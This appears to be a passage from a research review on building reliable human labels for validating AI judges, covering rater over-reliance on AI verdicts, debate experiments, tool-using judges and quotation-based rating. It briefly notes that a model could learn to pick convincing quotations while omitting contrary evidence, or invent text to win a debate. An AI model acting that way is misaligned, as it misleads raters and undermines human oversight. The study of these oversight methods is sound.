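Over-reliance means following an assistant when it is wrong. It can happen even when the assistant improves average accuracy. Suppose an assistant is right about 90 claims out of 100, and a rater working alone is right about 72 of those 90 and 6 of the other 10. If the rater always follows the assistant, the number of correct judgments rises from 78 to 90, but the rater is now wrong about the 6 claims that only the rater had judged correctly.

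| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Rater alone is right | 72 | 6 | 78 |
| Rater who always defers is right | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Deferring to the assistant raises the rater's overall accuracy by 12 points but lowers it from 60% to zero on the ten claims the assistant gets wrong. The rater's labels are then the same as the assistant's, so a developer gains nothing by paying the rater.

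An aid that makes labels more accurate can also make them a worse test of a model judge. Suppose a judge makes exactly the same mistakes as the assistant, which could happen if both use the same model. It would agree with a rater who defers to the assistant 100% of the time, while a perfect judge would agree only 90% of the time. The unaided rater's labels contain more than twice as many mistakes, but they still rank the two judges correctly, with the perfect judge agreeing 78% of the time and the flawed judge 76%.

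Experts often miss an AI system's mistakes, even when they don't defer to it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They revised only 21% of their own ratings where the judge was wrong and 17% where it was right, so its assessments had little effect on their ratings either way.

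### Verdict, confidence or quotations

Google DeepMind ran the most detailed comparison of what to show raters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) collected 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users, with correctness labels from high-quality human raters. The team built an AI checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the most common verdict. The checker's confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

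The checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual crowd raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, so people had more to contribute. The researchers tested nine kinds of help on those sentences, each with a different group of about 70 raters, and compared these groups with an unaided one.

Only showing raters search results and the selected quotations, without reasoning or a verdict, significantly improved their overall accuracy. Raters given this help were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for unaided raters. On sentences where the checker's hidden verdict was right, their accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 71.3% without help. Where the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could easily be chance. The quotations may still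 have helped in those cases because the checker had found good evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when the verdict was right, the best result for any kind of help. But it significantly lowered accuracy when the verdict was wrong, so there was no clear gain overall. Raters also relied too much on the verdict when it was shown with only a confidence level, even though they could see that the confidence was low on every one of these sentences and the researchers had warned them that the information could be misleading.

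In a later round, when the pool of raters had more practice, quotations no longer helped significantly. Unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and showing raters everything, including the verdict and confidence, made them less accurate overall. An aid that helps beginners therefore needs testing again once they have experience.

Verdicts and reasons can help more in other settings. In the *DeepFact* study by Huang and colleagues, they helped specialists who knew the field and were asked to audit an AI agent. The specialists often accepted the agent's correct suggestion after making a mistake themselves, and often rejected a wrong one when they had been right. Jain and colleagues, by contrast, tested crowd raters on the sentences where the study's checker was least reliable, which made following its verdicts riskier.

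### Sending the doubtful cases to people

A developer can also accept the checker's verdict when its confidence is high and have people decide the rest. If s is the share of cases that the checker decides, the accuracy of the combination is:

s × checker's accuracy on its cases + (1 − s) × people's accuracy on the rest

In the DeepMind study, the checker decided 85.4% of the sentences and was right on about 92.4% of them. The majority vote of several unaided raters was right on 71.3% of the remaining 280 sentences. The combined accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the checker alone. When raters had search results and quotations, their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%.

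The quotations may not account for all of that last gain, because the researchers had opened the experiment to earlier participants, who had more practice. In the later round, the combination reached 90.3% with unaided raters. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the results look slightly better than they would on new sentences.

Most of the remaining errors were in sentences that no person saw. The figures imply that the checker gave about 125 wrong verdicts on the sentences it decided, and that people gave about 43 on those they decided with help. Better human checking of the doubtful cases can't remove the checker's errors.

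Raters can also find doubtful claims by checking where two AI judges disagree. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an expert reviewed 100 claims about heart-disease guidelines that one AI judge had accepted. The expert found errors in 27.3% of the claims that a second judge had disputed, compared with 2.2% of randomly chosen ones. These rates are rough because they are based on only five errors, but they suggest that experts should check disputed claims first. The errors were easy to overlook. For example, two answers gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. This method can't flag a mistake that both judges make, and strong judges often make the same mistakes.

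### Two models arguing

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Each model is meant to expose the other's false statements, so the person doesn't have to find them alone.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the human raters could not. Each debater argued its case over three rounds, in up to 150 words per round, and could quote the story. Software marked which quotations were genuine.

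Raters picked the right answer 60% of the time without help, 78% after a single AI adviser argued for one answer, and 88% after a debate. The single adviser's answer was wrong half the time. In tests with model judges, accuracy rose with more persuasive debaters but fell with more persuasive single advisers, which can win with a false argument if nobody opposes them.

These results depend on the genuine quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a version of the story that supports the wrong answer, and the rater could not tell. Raters of chatbot answers can usually look up facts, so they may gain less from a debate than people who could not see the story.

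The gains were smaller on real factual claims. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 before and after talking to AI models that could cite sources. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single AI adviser left it roughly unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after). When people's first answer was right and the adviser argued against it, only 49.3% kept their answer.

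But an adviser that is wrong half the time is a weak alternative to debate. In that study, people were right about 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If they reacted the same way to a more reliable adviser, it would have to be right only about 70% of the time to match debate's average accuracy. With debate, people don't need to know how reliable the adviser is, and they are better protected when it would have been wrong.

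In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.5, debated little-known scientific and technological developments. By design, about half of the participants began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but did not improve after a session with a single adviser.

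The size of the gain is uncertain. The percentages match 38 and 53 correct answers out of 92, so the final accuracy isn't clearly better than chance. Replacing the first answers with random guesses would also have raised accuracy, from 41% to 50%. The researchers also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

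Debate did not improve raters' accuracy in the DeepMind study, though they were less likely to follow a wrong verdict. They saw two complete cases, one for each verdict. The debate had only one round, and the checker had not been trained to argue both sides. Raters also had twice as much text to read as with any other kind of help, so some may have ignored it.

### Giving the tools to a model judge

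Developers can give the same kinds of tools to model judges. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) added web search and code execution to several existing judges. A language model first selects the tools that suit the two answers. A checker based on SAFE looks up claims in factual text, and a program that can run calculations and tests checks code and maths. The judge then receives the results and picks an answer. If no tool seems useful, the system keeps the original judge's verdict.

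The researchers tested this on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. For the factual pairs, GPT-4o-mini wrote two long answers and the researchers added errors to one. The table shows how often judges picked the better answer. The detailed prompt, which comes from Arena-Hard, tells the judge to write its own answer first.

| Task | Prompt | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
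| Long factual answers | Simple | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | Detailed | 78% | 80% |
| Hard programming | Detailed | 38% | 72% |

Adding web search improved the judge with the simple prompt by 18 points, but switching to the detailed prompt without search improved it by 15. Adding search to the detailed prompt gained only 2 more points. When they didn't declare a tie, three non-expert human annotators picked the right answer in 76.8% of the factual pairs on average, slightly less often than the best judges with tools.

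Running the code made a much larger difference on the hard programming tasks. Without it, the judges chose the right program less than half the time. Each wrong program came from GPT-4, and each right one was an existing solution from the dataset, so the judges may have preferred GPT-4's style. Test results gave them a reason to choose the working program, but they still picked the wrong one more than a quarter of the time.

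Code execution did not reliably help with maths. On 116 school-level problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, judges with tools were right only about 56% of the time, and the judge with the detailed prompt did better without tools. On another set of maths problems, the judge with tools did better. Tools also helped with short factual answers and simple maths, but they lowered accuracy on simple programming tasks by up to 9 points. The judges were already right on over 97% of those tasks without tools, so mistakes in testing could easily outweigh any benefit.

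On ordinary chat and safety questions, where the tools were not supposed to help, accuracy fell by about 2 points at most. In nine of the 30 mistakes the researchers examined, the system had chosen the wrong tool. For example, it sometimes fact-checked two answers when the better one was a refusal to help with something harmful. In 18 of the 30, the judge had also been wrong without tools.

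## Do different raters, instructions or rating forms help?

Some changes to the rating procedure seem to help, but researchers have rarely compared them with an ordinary preference vote on answers labeled for correctness. Quotations let raters check whether a source supports an answer, although a supported answer can still be false. Screening removes careless raters cheaply, but it doesn't help careful ones find errors. The clearest measured gain came from having trained annotators search the web, consult AI models and skip unclear pairs. Only one study, with lawyers, measured how changing the rating form affects a model judge's apparent agreement with people.

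### Checking support instead of truth

Checking a claim from scratch is slow, and two raters may search in different places and reach different conclusions. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (*WebGPT*, 2021) tried to avoid this by training a version of GPT-3 to browse the web and quote passages alongside its answers. Raters did no research of their own and only had to decide whether each claim was common knowledge or supported by a reliable source.

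In the full procedure, raters judged how trustworthy the sources were, marked each claim for support and relevance, compared the answers on several scales and then made an overall choice. A comparison took about 10 minutes on average, so all 21,548 took roughly 3,600 hours. The full procedure probably took longer than 10 minutes, because for most of the project raters could usually skip every step except the overall choice.

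Raters agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. Nakano and colleagues argue that judging whether claims are supported gives more accurate and consistent labels than judging whether they are true. The agreement figures don't establish this, because no group rated the same answers without quotations.

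DeepMind's GopherCite gives better evidence that raters read the quotations. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, showed raters an answer with one exact quotation. Raters decided whether the answer was plausible, meaning a sensible reply to the question, and whether the quotation was enough to prove all of it. As a check, the researchers paired the reference answers to 115 factual questions with different passages from Wikipedia:

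| Evidence shown with the reference answer | Raters found it plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| Passage chosen by the dataset's annotators | 83.5% |
| Sentence most similar to the question and answer | 51.3% |
| First sentence of the article | 19.1% |
| Random sentence from the article | 3.5% |

The answers were the same each time, so GopherCite's raters were responding to the evidence. Search Arena's voters, by contrast, tended to favour answers with more citations even when the citations were irrelevant. GopherCite's raters had passed a selection test. They also saw the passage and had to answer a question about it, which probably explains much of the difference.

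A supported claim can still be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported. When raters instead compared the answers with lists of known correct and incorrect ones, they judged only 22.4% truthful, so at least 37% of the answers were supported but not true. For example, GopherCite answered that drinking Red Bull gives you wings, and quoted the company's slogan. Raters' comments suggest they knew such claims weren't literally true.

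These are trick questions, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary ones. WebGPT's answers to TruthfulQA were true 75% of the time. Its raters had to consider whether sources were trustworthy, which may have helped, but the two systems differed in many other ways.

Both research teams also warn that a model can learn to pick quotations that raters find convincing and leave out contrary evidence. Singhal and colleagues found length bias in a reward model trained on WebGPT's comparisons, so WebGPT's procedure did not prevent that bias.

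### Telling raters what matters most

When one answer is useful but contains an error, and the other is accurate but lacks detail, a rater has to decide which quality matters more. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first when they labelled answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

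The same pair of answers could therefore get opposite labels in training and in the final evaluation. A judge that put truth first would be marked wrong against the training labels for verdicts that would count as correct in the final evaluation. The training and test prompts came from different customers, so the results can't show how often the change of rule would reverse a rater's choice.

WebGPT's raters also had an order of priorities, with unsupported information first, then whether the answer dealt with the main question, and coherence near the end. The researchers didn't test this order against another.

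Telling raters what to prioritize can't help if they don't notice the error. Wu and Aji's crowd raters hardly distinguished correct answers from badly wrong ones, even when asked only about accuracy. Requiring raters to do a search or provide a supporting quotation should help more, because it changes how they check an answer.

### Marking each error

Raters can also mark individual errors before or instead of giving an overall verdict. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) argues that overall comparisons are unreliable when answers contain a mixture of faults. If one answer has a wrong date and the other repeats itself, a single vote doesn't record either problem. Marking each error's location and type shows the developer both problems and makes the rater look at every sentence.

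There is some evidence that having raters check for specific errors changes their overall verdicts. In Hosking and colleagues' study, people who had checked a list of errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely. The WebGPT researchers trained their reward model to predict some of the raters' detailed marks alongside their final choice, but this didn't significantly improve its accuracy at predicting those choices. That measure could miss an improvement, because a model that got better at spotting unsupported claims wouldn't score higher where the raters had overlooked them.

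A detailed rating form can also do worse than a simple choice between two versions. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers evaluate AI-written legal work on 30 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to write excellent, good and intermediate versions of each piece. On some tasks, the lawyers scored the versions against a checklist written by legal experts. On others, they compared two versions and chose one.

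| | Checklist | Choice between two |
|---|---|---|
| Intended better version came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

Guessing would give 50%, so the checklist barely separated the versions. But the better versions were usually longer. The researchers reversed the difference in length in 300 comparisons and estimated that about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. If the same share applies to all the comparisons, removing it would lower the lawyers' 66.9% to about 56%. Length may also have raised the checklist scores, since a longer document can cover more of the listed points.

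The intended quality levels are also not correctness labels, so a lawyer who preferred the "good" version to the "excellent" one may have had sound reasons. The checklists awarded points for structure, style and substance and deducted them for invented facts and other faults, so the result provides little evidence about forms designed only to catch factual errors.

In *DramaGrow* (2026), a test of AI judges for serial drama, raters pick one of two scripts or mark them as hard to distinguish. They also state their confidence and main reason, and quote one line as evidence. This lets other people check the reason for a vote, but raters may choose first and then look for a line to justify their choice.

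### Careless raters and careful ones

A common way to detect careless raters is an attention check, a question that anyone who reads it should get right. In the GopherCite project, raters had to answer at least three of four easy examples correctly, and about 85% passed. The researchers also ran a much stricter test, in which raters had to agree with the researchers' own ratings of 20 comparisons at least 85% of the time on support, plausibility and preference. Only 24 of 100 passed. Many attentive raters would therefore fail to match the researchers' judgments this closely.

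With only 20 comparisons, a rater whose long-run agreement with the researchers is 80% would score at least 17 out of 20 on a given one of the three measures about 41% of the time. Requiring agreement on preference also selects people who share the researchers' taste, which doesn't necessarily make them better at finding errors.

*PlaylistEval* (2026), which tests judges of long videos, used both kinds of measure. It recruited crowd workers with good records, made 10% of the tasks trivial attention checks and discarded all the ratings of anyone who failed. It also underlined the differences between the two answers so that careful raters could concentrate on them. The workers earned $8.23 an hour on average, so the attention checks added little to the cost.

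Public voting sites can't easily plant test questions, because visitors write their own prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing each user answers from a stronger and a weaker model and estimating the user's attentiveness from the choices:

P(user picks the stronger model) = ½ + η × (μ − ½)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If μ is 70% and a user picks the stronger model 60% of the time, η is 0.5. The site can then drop votes from users with a low η. In the researchers' experiments, this improved the models trained on the votes. But a user who often notices the stronger model's confident mistakes will pick it less often, and so get a lower η despite paying attention.

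Removing careless raters can even make votes a worse standard for model judges. In the invented example of the polish judge, raters picked the right answer 40% of the time when the wrong one was more polished. If a fifth of those raters were clicking at random, the others must have picked the right answer only 37.5% of the time. Removing the random clickers would then increase the polish judge's lead over a perfect judge from 6 points to 7.5.

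Minimum reading times have a similar limit. Wu and Aji made crowd raters wait 20 seconds before choosing, and many still missed major errors. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which tracked raters' mouse movements over 1,000 pairs of answers, points out that a quick decision can be reasonable, for instance when one answer is far too wordy. Raters can also spend time reading without checking any facts.

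Expert raters cost much more. Yang and colleagues value their lawyers' time at $48,500, or about $16 per evaluation. When choosing between versions, a lawyer agreed with the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time, so hiring experts didn't produce a single clear standard.

Letting raters abstain can remove guesses, but it also removes data. One GopherCite evaluation began with 307 questions, but because raters could skip, only 115 had ratings for every system being compared. WebGPT's researchers eventually stopped letting raters flag bad questions because they thought raters overused the option. If raters mostly skip close calls, a judge tested on the remaining pairs will look more reliable than it is on the skipped ones.

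### Search engines, AI help and skipped pairs

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, combined several of these measures to label training data for reward models. Each pair of answers came with AI-written notes on the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good answer should do. Annotators had to check facts with a search engine. They could also consult AI models, including to run code, but had to make the final decision themselves. Annotators discarded pairs they couldn't decide between.

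To see what helped, the researchers had the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs, each with a different procedure. They then trained reward models on the results and compared their average scores on benchmarks that include both preference and correctness labels:

| Labelling procedure | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 |
| Conversation and answers only | 71.4 |
| AI-written notes added | 72.1 |
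| Full procedure, with search and AI models | 74.2 |

Reading the answers without help added only 0.4 points. That could be due to the choice of pairs, since the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before the new labelling. The full procedure added 3.2 points, a much clearer gain, but the test doesn't separate the effects of search engines, AI models and stricter rules.

In another experiment, having AI models filter the data raised the score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Liu and colleagues conclude that human checking is crucial. But the human checkers could use search engines and AI models, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from human judgment.

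The researchers also relabelled pairs that people had already verified. On objective questions, people without AI tools matched the verified labels 81% of the time, AI models alone 75%, and people and AI models together 87%. The verified labels came from people who had used AI tools, so this comparison favours methods that use them too.

Skywork's procedure was fairly cheap and quick, at $0.10 to $0.70 and 10 seconds to 5 minutes per pair, partly because AI models marked answers to objective questions as correct or incorrect before annotators read them. If the annotators accepted wrong AI verdicts, as Si and colleagues' raters often did, a judge that made the same mistakes would look more accurate than it was.

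### The effect on a judge's score

Most of these studies measured how well raters agreed, how they treated evidence, or how well a reward model trained on their labels performed. *DramaGrow* and *PlaylistEval* used their procedures to test judges but didn't compare the results with those from an ordinary vote. Skywork's researchers used their verified labels to choose between versions of a reward model, which is a form of judge validation. They didn't test whether ordinary votes would have led to a different choice.

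Yang and colleagues came closest to testing the effect on validation. They had AI judges evaluate the same legal work with both the checklist and the choice between two versions. For each task, they compared the judge's ranking of the three quality levels with the lawyers' ranking. The average rank correlations were:

| Judge | Checklist | Choice between two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.200 | 0.375 |
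| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.242 | 0.611 |

With the checklist, the two judges' ratings look about equally far from the lawyers'. With a choice between two documents, the smaller judge looks much closer to the lawyers, so the form could change which judge a developer picks. The figures are rough because each task has only three levels to rank, and they can't show which judge was more accurate. If the judges favoured longer documents, as the lawyers seem to have done, that shared preference could explain some of the higher correlation.
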